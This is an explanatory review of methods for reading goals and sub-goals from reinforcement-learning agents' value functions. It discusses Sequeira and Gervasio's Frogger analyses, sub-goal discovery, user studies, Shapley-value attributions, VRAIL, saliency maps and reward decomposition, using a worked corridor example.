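Sequeira and Gervasio use the local maxima to warn people about agents that have learned something unintended. The designer lists the states that an observer would expect to be goals. Any local maximum missing from the list is a *contradictory goal*. The user can investigate it by watching the agent there or asking for likely paths to the known goals. In Frogger, they counted any maximum without a lilypad directly ahead as a contradictory goal. They found none for two of their agents and three for a third, which never learned to reach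 the lilypads.

This check can catch an agent that has learned to expect reward in the wrong place. It is less useful for finding unexpected means, because a means that earns no reward creates no maximum. In the corridor, the check would flag nothing if the designer listed only cell 4 with the key. If picking up the key earned +3, it would flag cell 2, even though the agent does exactly what the designer wants. The check also gives no warning when an expected sub-goal is missing from the maxima. A designer who listed "has just picked up the key" would not learn that this state is actually a minimum.

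*Contradictory values* are states where an agent's actions rank differently by value than by immediate reward. An onlooker who sees only the rewards may be puzzled when the agent passes one up. For each state, Sequeira and Gervasio rescale the action values to add up to 1, do the same with the average rewards, and compare the two sets of proportions using the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold, they identify the actions that contribute most to it, and can explain the agent's choice by showing that it leads to a sub-goal.

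Suppose that in cell 2 without the key, the agent could also end the episode by taking a coin worth 1. The coin then has all of the immediate reward but only 8% of the total action value. The divergence is 0.80, and a good explanation is that the agent passes up the coin because fetching the key is worth 6.56.

Without the coin, neither move from cell 2 earns a reward. Sequeira and Gervasio do not specify how to rescale rewards that are all zero, or values that are negative, as at the pit. If we treat the two zero rewards as equal shares, the divergence is only 0.002, because the values of the two moves are also close. The method can therefore pick out a means when the agent gives up a reward to pursue it, but the corridor agent gives up nothing to fetch its key.

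### Methods designed to find means

Researchers looked for sub-goals to speed up learning long before anyone wanted to use them as explanations. An agent that explores at random rarely finds a long sequence of correct moves, but it can learn a short skill, such as reaching a doorway, and reuse it.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals*, McGovern and Barto (2001) look for *bottlenecks*, regions that the agent tends to visit on successful runs but not on unsuccessful ones. In a grid of two rooms joined by a doorway, counting every visit to each square did not pick out the doorway, because the agent spent most of its time wandering inside the rooms. Counting each square at most once per run made the doorway much easier to see.

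To take failures into account as well, they score each candidate state by its *diverse density*:

DD = ∏ [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − pⱼ)] × ∏ [∏ⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

The first outer product covers the successful runs and the second covers the unsuccessful ones. Within a run, pⱼ measures how close the j-th state visited is to the candidate. A state scores highly if every successful run passed through or near it and no unsuccessful run did. McGovern and Barto exclude states close to the start and end of a run, which would otherwise score well without being useful sub-goals. They also require a candidate to keep reappearing as learning continues. The agent then learns a separate policy for reaching each accepted state.

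McGovern and Barto mention a key that opens a door as a case where their approach should help. In the corridor, every successful run passes through all four states with the key, while a run that ends in the pit before the agent fetches the key passes through none of them. Bottleneck detection can thus find the means that the local maxima miss, without using the agent's values. It would work less well if the agent often took the key and then fell into the pit, because those failures would count against the same four states.

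There is also no good reason to prefer one of the four, because the agent needs to have the key but can be standing anywhere. A local maximum of V, however, is always a complete state. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) similarly criticises existing methods for using sub-goals that specify every aspect of the state, so that the resulting skills apply only in narrow regions and the agent ends up with far too many of them. Its algorithm instead picks a small set of relevant features for each sub-goal. "Has the key" would be a sub-goal of this kind.

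The method most similar to the outlier test is in Rafati and Noelle (2018), *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, which looks for unusual transitions. It flags a transition if the reward is unusually large or the state changes abruptly, as when a game switches to a new screen. It then groups the remaining experiences into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a further sub-goal. The main test was a grid of four rooms where reaching a key earned a reward of +10 and then reaching a lock earned +40. The method found both the key and the lock, and with four clusters the centres lay near the middles of the rooms.

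The key was easy to find because it gave a reward. In the corridor, where the key gives no reward, Rafati and Noelle's method could detect it only as an abrupt change in the state. If the key did give a reward there, the method would store the state after the transition, which is cell 1 with the key. That is a more natural sub-goal than the local maximum in cell 2, where the agent does not have the key yet.

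In the four rooms, the designers rewarded reaching the key, which they meant as a step towards the lock. An ordinary agent, trained for comparison, learned to reach the key but then got stuck in that area, which Rafati and Noelle attribute to the high reward there. Rewarding a sub-goal makes it easier to detect, but can also keep the agent from going on to the final goal.

### Useful sub-goals and the agent's own

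These methods find states that would be *useful* for an agent to aim at, whether or not it is aiming at them. Rafati and Noelle first tested theirs on an agent that walked at random for 100 episodes. The method still found the key, the lock and the rooms, although the agent was not trying to reach any of them. The researchers also chose the number of clusters. When they used six or eight instead of four, the method divided some rooms into several sub-goals, and the agent learned equally well.

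The sub-goals the methods find also depend on where the agent has been. Rafati and Noelle (2019) report in *Efficient Exploration through Intrinsic Motivation Learning for Unsupervised Subgoal Discovery* that a random walk in the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* reached only two ladders and a rope. An agent that practised moving to chosen targets explored far more of the room, and the method then found the key and the doors.

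*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* addresses more directly what a particular agent is doing, because its method starts from a given policy. The method identifies "strategic states", which it treats as sub-goals, and uses them to explain what the policy will do within a fixed distance of the current state. For a robot arm lifting a cup, the sub-goals would be the stages of the lift.

An agent can also have sub-goals in a literal sense if its designers build them in. Rafati and Noelle's full system has two parts, each with its own action values. One chooses a sub-goal from the list of discovered states, and the other chooses moves to reach it. The second part typically earns an internal reward of +1 for arriving and −1 for every other step. It receives the current sub-goal as an input, so an observer can look up what the agent is aiming for at any moment. The corridor agent has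 no such input, only sixteen action values, and the key affects them in the same way as any other step towards the door.

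## What happened when the method was tried on agents and shown to people?

The corridor is small enough that anyone can check a reading of its values by hand. Sequeira and Gervasio tried their analyses on a harder case, three agents that had learned to play Frogger. They then used the analyses to select short clips and asked people to judge the agents from those clips.

### Three agents that played Frogger

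In Frogger, the frog starts at the bottom of the screen and has to cross a road, a strip of grass and a river to reach the lilypads at the top. It crosses the river on floating logs. Getting two frogs onto lilypads completes a level, after which the cars and logs move faster. A player has three lives and loses one by failing to complete a level in 100 moves.

The agents saw only part of the screen. Their state had four features, which recorded what was visible to the north, south, east and west: nothing, water, a car, a log, a lilypad or the edge of the screen. They lost 1 point for every move, 200 for a death and 300 for losing their last life. They gained 5,000 for reaching a lilypad.

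Sequeira and Gervasio tuned the *optimized* agent by hand to play well. The *high-vision* agent could see cars from more than twice as far away, which made it too cautious on the road. The *fear-water* agent had the same vision as the optimized one but lost 10,000 points for dying in the river. Its action values also started at 0, while those of the other two started at 5,000. Each agent trained by Q-learning for 2,000 games and then played 2,000 test games, and the analyses used all 4,000 games.

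| | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level reached in tests | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lives lost in the river | 2,395 | 411 | 0 |
| Lives lost to cars | 1,051 | 888 | 3,604 |
| Lives lost to the move limit | 14 | 3,027 | 2,396 |
| Value outliers | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Local maxima | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Local minima | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Contradictory goals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

At the optimized agent's maxima, the frog faced a lilypad. The agent's minima included the bottom corners of the screen and the starting position. The high-vision agent's were very similar. Sequeira and Gervasio give the number of value outliers but do not list the situations, so readers cannot tell from the results whether the outlier test found anything like a goal.

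They take the optimized agent's larger number of maxima and minima as a sign that it understood the task better. The counts don't support this very well, because the high-vision agent played much better than fear-water but had fewer maxima. The high-vision agent also had more value outliers than the optimized agent, which played better still.

The outlier counts are also surprisingly low. The optimized agent met 348 different observations, each with four possible moves, for a total of 1,392 state-action pairs. If their values followed a normal distribution, about 63 would lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, but the rule flagged only eight. The number of outliers probably depends more on the shape of the distribution than on how much an agent has learned.

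### Was the fear-water agent's best state a goal?

The Fear-water agent's highest-valued state had water to the north, a car to the south, nothing to the east and the edge of the screen to the west. This describes the left end of the middle grass strip. Sequeira and Gervasio call this state the agent's learned goal. In the lowest-valued state, the agent was surrounded by cars.

The analysis exposed a problem with fear-water, an agent whose designers had deliberately spoiled its reward. All three of its maxima were contradictory goals, so a designer who saw them would know that something had gone wrong. The test scores would have revealed this too, since fear-water lost all three lives in every game and never reached a lilypad. But the maximum also shows where the agent expected to do best, and a designer could guess from that position that the river was the obstacle.

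"Goal" is still a doubtful word for this state. If fear-water never reached a lilypad in training either, every reward it received was negative. Its action values started at 0, and each update moved one of them towards a negative reward plus a discounted value of at most 0, so none could rise above 0. The highest-valued state in such a table is the one with the smallest expected loss, and a strip of grass without cars may simply have been the least bad state in the table.

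The state could even have ranked highest because the agent knew little about it. A single untried move would be enough, because its initial value of 0 is higher than any negative value the agent has learned. Sequeira and Gervasio report neither the state's value nor how often the agent visited it, so we can't rule this out.

The experiment also does not show that the penalty for drowning made the agent worse. Fear-water differed from the optimized agent in its initial values too, and these can steer learning much as an extra reward does. Sequeira and Gervasio set them to 0 to make the agent less likely to find the lilypads by chance while exploring. They did not train an agent with only one of the two changes.

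The test results suggest that the river was worth crossing even with the penalty. The optimized agent completed an average of 3.6 levels per game, which requires reaching 7.2 lilypads, and died in the river 1.2 times. Under fear-water's rewards, ignoring discounting, the same play would have earned 36,000 points for lilypads and lost about 12,000 for drowning. Fear-water's own games ended at roughly −1,000 points. Staying out of the water was a bad way to maximise its training reward, and its action values reflect how little it had learned about that reward.

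### Agents with neural networks

With their later IXDRL toolkit, Sequeira and Gervasio studied three agents that used neural networks.

The first agent controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. Its average state value was above 0.5 on the toolkit's scale from −1 to 1, the highest of the three agents. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute this to its good performance. But the scale runs from each agent's own lowest value to its own highest, so a mediocre agent with a few disastrous moments could have just as high an average.

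The second agent played Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Sequeira and Gervasio sorted 1,000 runs, each ending when the agent lost a life, into five clusters using only the toolkit's measures, not the game score. In this game, high value did go with good play. The cluster with the highest average value contained 70 runs with the same successful strategy, in which the agent broke through both sides of the wall so that the ball bounced along the top and destroyed the bricks from above.

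The cluster with the lowest value contained 190 runs from late in the game, when few bricks were left and the agent eventually lost its last lives. In the toolkit, a low value counts as a sign that an agent is far from its goals, but here it could be low because the agent was close to finishing and had few rewards left to earn.

In the *StarCraft II* task, the agent destroyed the enemy building in 36% of runs, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in the rest. To find out what the agent's state value depended on, Sequeira and Gervasio trained a second model to predict it from 529 descriptive features and used a feature-attribution method to divide credit for each prediction among them. The most important features included the distance to the building, whether the agent was attacking it and the health of both armies. During an attack, the value was higher when the agent's units were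 closer to the building.

These results fit the task, but they do not show which things the agent values as ends and which as means. The training reward included a large reward for capturing the building and smaller ones for gaining units and destroying enemy units. A healthy army could raise the value because it helps capture the building, because it leads to the smaller rewards, or both. Sequeira and Gervasio did not test whether the toolkit helps people understand an agent.

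### What viewers learned from the Frogger clips

The researchers tested video summaries of the Frogger agents on 82 people recruited online and kept the answers of 77, excluding those who did badly on a quiz about the game or finished too quickly. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of summary, with the three agents side by side, and thought the players were human. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds. No summary used value outliers, so the study provides no evidence about how people would interpret them.

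The viewers said where each player spent its time and where it needed practice. They also rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. Nobody asked them what the player was trying to achieve.

The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their answers and the test games, so lower figures mean more accurate answers. The first three columns of figures are for questions about where each agent spent its time, and the last two are for questions about how the three agents compared with one another.

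| Clips | Time: optimized | Time: high-vision | Time: fear-water | Relative level | Relative need for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Consistent choices | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Inconsistent choices | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
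| Consistent and inconsistent | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent situations | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and rare | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each type | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Path from minimum to maximum | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Showing only maxima misled people about where the high-vision and fear-water agents spent their time. At its maxima, the high-vision agent was on a log beside a lilypad, so viewers saw little of the road, where it spent much of its time. Their ratings of its ability to reach advanced levels were also further from the truth after seeing maxima (0.95) than after seeing minima (0.48), on another scale from 0 to 1. But viewers who saw maxima could still judge fairly well which agents needed more help.

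Minima had the opposite effect, leading viewers to underestimate the optimized agent and to think that fear-water's limitations were much like those of the other two. Adding maxima corrected most of this. A summary with one clip of every type did not work as well, and viewers were least confident about it. They were most confident after seeing a single path from a minimum to a maximum, which also gave them a fairly accurate idea of how the agents compared.

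Some of the most accurate summaries did not use values. Clips of consistent and inconsistent choices gave the best overall picture of where the agents spent their time, and clips of frequent and rare situations were among the best for comparing the agents. Selecting either kind of clip requires only counts of what the agent saw and did.

Some of the scores for fear-water are unreliable because of how Sequeira and Gervasio computed them. They measured an agent's need for practice in each region by its deaths there. Fear-water never died in the river because it never went in, so a viewer who said it needed practice there would have counted as wrong, although Sequeira and Gervasio themselves say the river was its main difficulty. On the scale for individual ability ratings, fear-water scored 0.98 or 0.99 with every kind of summary. This is because it reached level 1 and lost three lives in every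 game, and on that scale any spread in people's ratings counts as almost a total mismatch when the agent's result never varies.

### Choosing between agents and taking over from them

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS, which selects states with a large gap between the best and worst action values, on three Pac-Man agents. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a small bonus for picking the better one.

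The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the run. The opening clips were misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on. A second experiment with 48 people tested a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids similar clips. With this version, the odds of choosing correctly between the two weakest agents were 4.2 times as high as with the original.

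People clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only for the best agent. Amir and Amir suggest that the weaker agents had a smaller range of skills to show, or that their action values were too inaccurate to identify the important moments. The second explanation, if correct, would be a problem for anyone who wants to use action values to diagnose a badly trained agent.

Huang and colleagues studied trust in two experiments. In the first, 72 people saw critical states the researchers had assembled by hand for the video game Pong, some with deliberate errors. A wrong action in a critical state sharply reduced trust. Missing or wrongly included critical states did not significantly change people's ratings. People may therefore notice an agent's wrong actions more easily than its mistakes about which states are critical.

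The second experiment used two trained driving policies with similar crash rates, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, ten random states or a minute of driving. They then said in which situations they would take control. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more willing to take over from the worse policy. Huang and colleagues leave open whether people should trust a policy that performs well but has strange critical states, though they suspect not, because it may fail in unfamiliar situations.

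Both sets of experiments show that action values can help people judge how *well* an agent behaves, but they did not examine what the agent was trying to do.

### Naming an agent's goal

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents with different priorities, such as speed or keeping to the right-hand lane on a motorway. The agents learned a separate action value for each kind of reward. Some participants saw these values as bar charts beside still images of the game, and others saw only video clips. Both groups had to say which of two rewards an agent put first, or whether it was indifferent.

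The bar charts improved accuracy in both the driving game (127 people) and Pac-Man (159 people), while choosing the clips with HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bar charts for its most important states ranked these two correctly 55% of the time. People who saw only the HIGHLIGHTS videos did so 26% of the time, no better than guessing among the three answers.

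The Pac-Man result is less convincing because the bar charts displayed the same kind of information that Septon and colleagues had used to decide which answers were correct. They had watched the agents play and inspected their action values, since the size of a reward was a poor guide to an agent's preferences. One agent, for example, pursued ordinary pills most because the maze contained so many of them, although each was worth less than a power pill or a ghost.

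Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people to identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play the game Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. One hundred people saw four kinds of explanation and chose among the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

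| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's reward at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The reward forecast is the closest of these to an action value. Most of its advantage over guessing came from one goal, losing a life, which people identified about half the time because only that agent's forecast included negative rewards. Their accuracy for the other three goals was about 30%. People had the forecast for each step, with the size and timing of every expected reward, which is more information than a single action value provides.

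Viewers also rated the forecast the hardest explanation to use, and several said the survey or the explanations confused them. Clearer instructions might have raised the scores. Confidence predicted accuracy poorly for every explanation except the video. People who were very confident after reading a description of the agent's next action were right only 21% of the time. Towers and colleagues point to a similar mismatch in the study by Septon and colleagues and in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which asked people which objects mattered most to Pac-Man agents.

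## How is a value divided among features and kinds of reward?

An action value is a single number for a whole situation. In the corridor, a state has two features, the cell and the key. Stepping through the door has a value of 10.00 in one such state, but that number does not show how much each feature contributes. Some methods divide a value among the features of the state, while others divide it among the kinds of reward the agent expects to collect.

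### Averaging over states that share a feature

Sequeira and Gervasio apply their outlier rule to single features as well as to whole states, because a feature's contribution can be "diluted" in an analysis of complete observations alone. The feature-level rule compares feature-action pairs. They give no formula for combining the values of the many states in which a feature occurs, but when they analyze how predictable an action's results are, they average over all the observations in which the feature is active. If we average values in the same way, we get these averages for the corridor.

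| Feature | Left | Right | Pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 5.93 | 4.96 | −10.00 |
| Key | 7.13 | 8.60 | −10.00 |
| Cell 1 | 6.56 | 7.29 | – |
| Cell 2 | 6.56 | 6.71 | – |
| Cell 3 | 6.60 | 6.89 | – |
| Cell 4 | 6.71 | 7.39 | −10.00 |

Moving right with the key has the highest average, so this table highlights the key, unlike the outlier test on whole states and the local maxima. But the rule still does not flag it, because its z-score among these fifteen entries is only 0.77. At λ = 2, the rule now narrowly misses even the pit, whose z-score is −1.99, because the same danger appears under three features and the three copies inflate the standard deviation.

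Averaging can also make value from one feature appear to come from another. Cell 1 is the furthest from the door and has the lowest value of the four states with the key. Yet moving right from cell 1 has a higher average value than moving right from cell 2 or cell 3. The agent picks up the key on entering cell 1, so it always has the key there, while the averages for cells 2 and 3 mix states with and without the key. Someone reading the table could wrongly conclude that the agent values cell 1 for its own sake.

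Sequeira and Gervasio use a separate analysis to find features that occur together. It uses the *Jaccard index*, the number of observations containing both features divided by the number containing at least one of them. In Frogger they counted sets of features with an index of 0.4 or more. On the corridor's shortest route, the agent holds the key in four states and is in cell 1 in one of them, so the index is 0.25 and the overlap would be missed at this threshold. If a lamp lit up whenever the agent held the key, the two features would have an index of 1 and the analysis would find them. But their averages would be identical, so averaging could not show which of them the value depends on.

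### Shapley values, step by step

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a more careful way to share credit, using game theory to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. To explain a value, we treat the features of a state as the players and the value as the payoff. We reveal the features one at a time and note how much each one changes the expected value. Because the change depends on which features we already know, we average each feature's change over every possible order.

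Suppose a state in a mining game has a value of 1 if a diamond and a pickaxe are both present, and 0 otherwise. Each is present half the time, independently of the other. We want to explain the value of a state that has both. Before we know anything about the state, its expected value is 0.25. Learning that one of the items is present raises it to 0.5, and learning that the other is also present raises it to 1.

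| Order | Change from diamond | Change from pickaxe |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond first | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Pickaxe first | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The two shares add up to 0.75, the difference between the actual value and the 0.25 we expected at the start. For n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where C ranges over all sets of features that do not include i, |C| is the number of features in C, and v(C) is the expected value when we know only the features in C. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in C come before i.

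Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four fairness conditions. The shares must add up to the whole difference, features that always make the same change must get equal shares, and a feature that never changes anything must get nothing. If two games are added together, each feature's share in the combined game must equal the sum of its shares in the two games.

The shares depend on how often each feature occurs. If diamonds are present only a tenth of the time, the expected value starts at 0.05. It rises to 0.5 if we first learn that a diamond is present, and to 0.1 if we first learn that the agent has a pickaxe. The diamond's share is now the average of 0.45 and 0.90, which is 0.675, and the pickaxe's is the average of 0.05 and 0.50, which is 0.275, although the reward is the same and still requires both items. If the agent also carries a pickaxe at all times, the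 diamond gets 0.9 and the pickaxe gets 0, even though the agent still needs it. A Shapley value therefore measures how much a feature accounts for the difference in value between this state and the usual one.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) presents a framework called SVERL. The paper argues that dividing a reinforcement-learning agent's value function among features explains neither how the agent behaves nor how well it performs, because the calculation doesn't account for how the agent would act with less information. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) develops SVERL into three kinds of explanation.

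An explanation of *behaviour* divides up the probability that the agent takes a certain action. An explanation of an *outcome* divides up the return the agent would actually collect, including the effect of the worse choices it would make in this state if it could not observe some features. An explanation of a *prediction* divides up an estimate of the return, while the agent still sees every feature. All three calculations fill in unknown features by averaging over the states that match the known ones, weighted by how often the agent visits each state.

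The corridor shows how much the three can differ. An expert agent visits six states equally often on its way to the prize. We can explain the moment in cell 2 when it is about to turn left to fetch the key.

| | Behaviour: probability of left | Outcome: return collected | Prediction: estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature known | 0.33 | 4.75 | 7.81 |
| Share of "no key" | +0.58 | +1.43 | −1.17 |
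| Share of "cell 2" | +0.08 | +0.38 | −0.08 |
| Both features known | 1.00 | 6.56 | 6.56 |

Having no key lowers the prediction by 1.17, because the states without the key come early in the route, when the prize is still far away. But observing that it has no key raises the agent's outcome by 1.43, because four of the six moves on the route go right, and an agent that could observe neither feature would usually go right here and waste time. So the same feature correctly gets a negative share in one column and a positive share in another.

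Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with noughts and crosses. In their example, the agent must block a line of two or lose. Both players play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw and every state has a value of 0. The outcome explanation gives most of the credit to the opponent's two marks, which the agent needs to see in order to block them. The prediction explanation divides up the agent's learned values, so it gives every square 0, including the two with those marks.

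In the Minesweeper example, the agent loses a point for opening a square with a mine under it. The outcome explanation highlights the one numbered square that determines where the second mine is. The prediction explanation gives positive shares to opened squares and negative shares to unopened ones, because the agent is usually safer later in the game. Features that only show the agent's progress can therefore look like things it values.

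Dividing a learned value among features always explains a prediction, which limits its use for reading goals. When the corridor agent is at the door in cell 4 with the key, the value is 10.00. Cell 4 gets a share of 1.80 and the key only 0.39, even though the same cell would be worth 5.31 without the key. The key's share is small because the expert never stands in cell 4 without it, so once we know the cell, learning about the key adds nothing to the prediction.

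Averaging the shares over everything the agent experiences does not rank the features overall either. Beechey and colleagues proved that for predictions, this average is always 0 for every feature. In the corridor, the key feature's share ranges from −1.56 at the start to 1.17 in cell 3 on the way back, and its six shares add up to 0.

Beechey and colleagues also warn against reading causes into the numbers, and their own work suggests that people can find a sensible reason for either of two opposite results. In the Taxi game, a taxi must collect a passenger and deliver them to a destination. In 2023, they explained why the taxi's y coordinate contributed more to its performance than its x coordinate. They wrote that knowing y kept the agent from trying to pick up the passenger in the wrong place. In 2025, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates' contributions.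 They now say that the discussion was not entirely wrong but considered only some of the combinations of features.

### Features that occur together, and the cost of the calculation

Features in real tasks are often correlated, and there are two common ways to handle this. Suppose a lamp in the mining game lights up exactly when a diamond is present, and the agent's value doesn't depend on the lamp. With diamonds and pickaxes again each present half the time, SVERL's usual method gives the pickaxe 0.417 and the diamond and the lamp 0.167 each. The lamp gets a share because observing it gives the same information as observing the diamond.

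The alternative fills in the unknown features as though they were independent of the known ones. The lamp then gets 0, and the diamond and pickaxe return to 0.375 each. This seems better for finding out what the agent values, since a feature that has no effect on the value function gets no share. But it requires the value of states that never occur, such as a lit lamp without a diamond. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first method because an agent's output in an impossible state is hard to interpret. They add that neural networks tend to use every available feature to some extent, so a share of exactly 0 is rare in practice.

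The popular software package SHAP makes the independence assumption, according to the 2023 paper. Sequeira and colleagues used SHAP values to find which elements of a task most influence an agent's behaviour, as measured by their toolkit. One of the two forms of the lamp problem applies to such results too.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because each additional feature doubles the number of sets to consider. Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board has about 175,000 states and 16 features, which give 65,536 sets. Beechey and colleagues describe this as the limit of what they could feasibly compute exactly.

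In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one neural network to predict an action probability or a value when some features are hidden, and another to predict the Shapley values. Explaining a new state then takes a single calculation. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training took hardly more updates on a version with at least 280 billion states than on one with at least 43 million.

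Nobody can compute the correct answers for games of that size, so the low training error there shows only that the second network's output is close to the first's. Beechey and Şimşek also tried to keep the explanations up to date while an agent was learning. The error rose sharply when the agent's policy changed quickly, unless they updated the explaining networks at least ten times for every update to the agent. They have not yet tested whether the explanations help people.

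### Fitting a simple formula to the values

Another approach is to replace the value function with a formula simple enough to read. Kim, Jang and Han (2025), in *VRAIL*, fit one of two formulas to an agent's state values:

V(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ  or  V(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where xᵢ is the i-th feature of the state. The linear formula gives each feature one weight, and the quadratic formula also gives a weight to each pair of features.

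The choice of formula matters whenever features work in combination. In the mining game, if each item is present half the time, the best linear fit gives the diamond and the pickaxe a weight of one third each, so it estimates a value of 0.67 for a state that has both, instead of 1. If diamonds are present only a tenth of the time, the weights become 0.47 for the diamond and 0.05 for the pickaxe. The linear weights therefore depend on how often each item appears, much as Shapley values do. The quadratic formula fits perfectly in both cases, with all the weight on the pair and none on either item alone, but it could not perfectly fit a rule that needed three items at once.

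Kim and colleagues tested VRAIL on Taxi. The agent loses 1 point for an ordinary action, earns 20 for delivering the passenger, and loses 10 for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. Picking up the passenger correctly earns no bonus, yet "passenger is in the taxi" had the highest linear weight of the 19 features, averaged over ten training runs. In the quadratic version, combinations of this feature with others also had consistently high weights. They conclude that VRAIL identifies having the passenger as a sub-goal.

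Picking up the passenger is a means to the reward but is not itself rewarded, and looking for local maxima of value misses such means. But states with the passenger on board would have high values simply because the agent is closer to the reward, as in the corridor after it has picked up the key, so the weight alone does not show that the agent treats the pick-up as something to aim for.

Weights are also hard to compare across all 19 features. The features are yes-or-no indicators for five rows, five columns, five passenger positions and four destinations, and exactly one indicator in each group is on at any time. Adding 5 to every row weight and subtracting 5 from every column weight would therefore leave all the estimated values unchanged. Only weights within the same group can be meaningfully compared, such as the weight for "in the taxi" and the weights for the four places where the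 passenger might be waiting.

VRAIL also feeds the fitted formula back into training. After each fit, it changes the reward to

R′ = R + γV(next state) − V(current state)

and trains the agent further before fitting again. This is *potential-based shaping*, a change to the reward that alters values but leaves the optimal policy the same. The change complicates the reading, because an agent that learned the new reward perfectly would have its value in each state lowered by exactly the amount that the formula assigns to that state. A perfect fit would leave nothing to find in the next round. Kim and colleagues do not say whether they add this amount back before refitting.

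The feedback may help the agent learn. All ten runs with the linear formula reached the required score, compared with nine for the quadratic formula and eight for an ordinary deep Q-network. These differences are too small to be convincing. Even if the linear formula had no effect, both failures in the linear and ordinary groups would fall in the ordinary group about 24% of the time. The quadratic version learned faster, reaching an average reward of +5 after about 660 rounds of training, compared with 718 for the ordinary network and 736 for the linear version. In a variant of Taxi with no penalty for each move, VRAIL worked poorly.

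### Maps of what raises the value

An agent that plays from a screen has thousands of pixels as its features. Researchers usually show their influence with a *saliency map*, an image that highlights the parts of the input that matter most to an output. If the output is the agent's value, the map shows which parts of the screen raise or lower it. A gradient map shows how much the value would change if any one pixel changed very slightly. To make a perturbation map, researchers blur or remove one patch of the image at a time and measure how much the value changes.

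Such maps do not divide the value as Shapley values do. Removing either the diamond or the pickaxe in the mining game lowers the value from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1, however rare diamonds are, and the scores add up to twice the value. If the screen shows two coins and the agent needs only one, removing either coin changes nothing, so the map highlights neither. Beechey and colleagues add that some of these methods can give different results for two networks with identical outputs.

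In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) studied an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past saws and enemies to reach a coin. They traced the agent's value output back to an intermediate layer of the network, rather than to single pixels, and found groups of units there that responded to recognisable objects. Coins tended to raise the value, while saws and enemies tended to lower it. To check this, they edited the network's weights so that it could no longer detect a particular kind of obstacle, and the agent then failed more often because of that obstacle. The edit is much better evidence than the tracing alone, because it changed the agent's behaviour in the way they expected from the tracing.

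Many users of saliency maps never make such a check. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used the maps to explain game-playing agents, and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to prove wrong. They then tested some of these explanations by changing the games. In Breakout, for example, maps seemed to show that agents had learned to aim for a tunnel through the wall of bricks. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighting did not reliably move with it. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers must then test by experiment. So if a map highlights a coin, an observer should test whether the agent's value depends on the coin by moving or removing it.

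### Dividing a value by kind of reward

All the methods so far divide a value among things the agent observes. *Reward decomposition* divides it among the things the agent is paid for. Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) proposed this as a way of explaining agents in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. The designer splits the reward into named parts that add up to the total, and the agent learns a separate action value for each part c:

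Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

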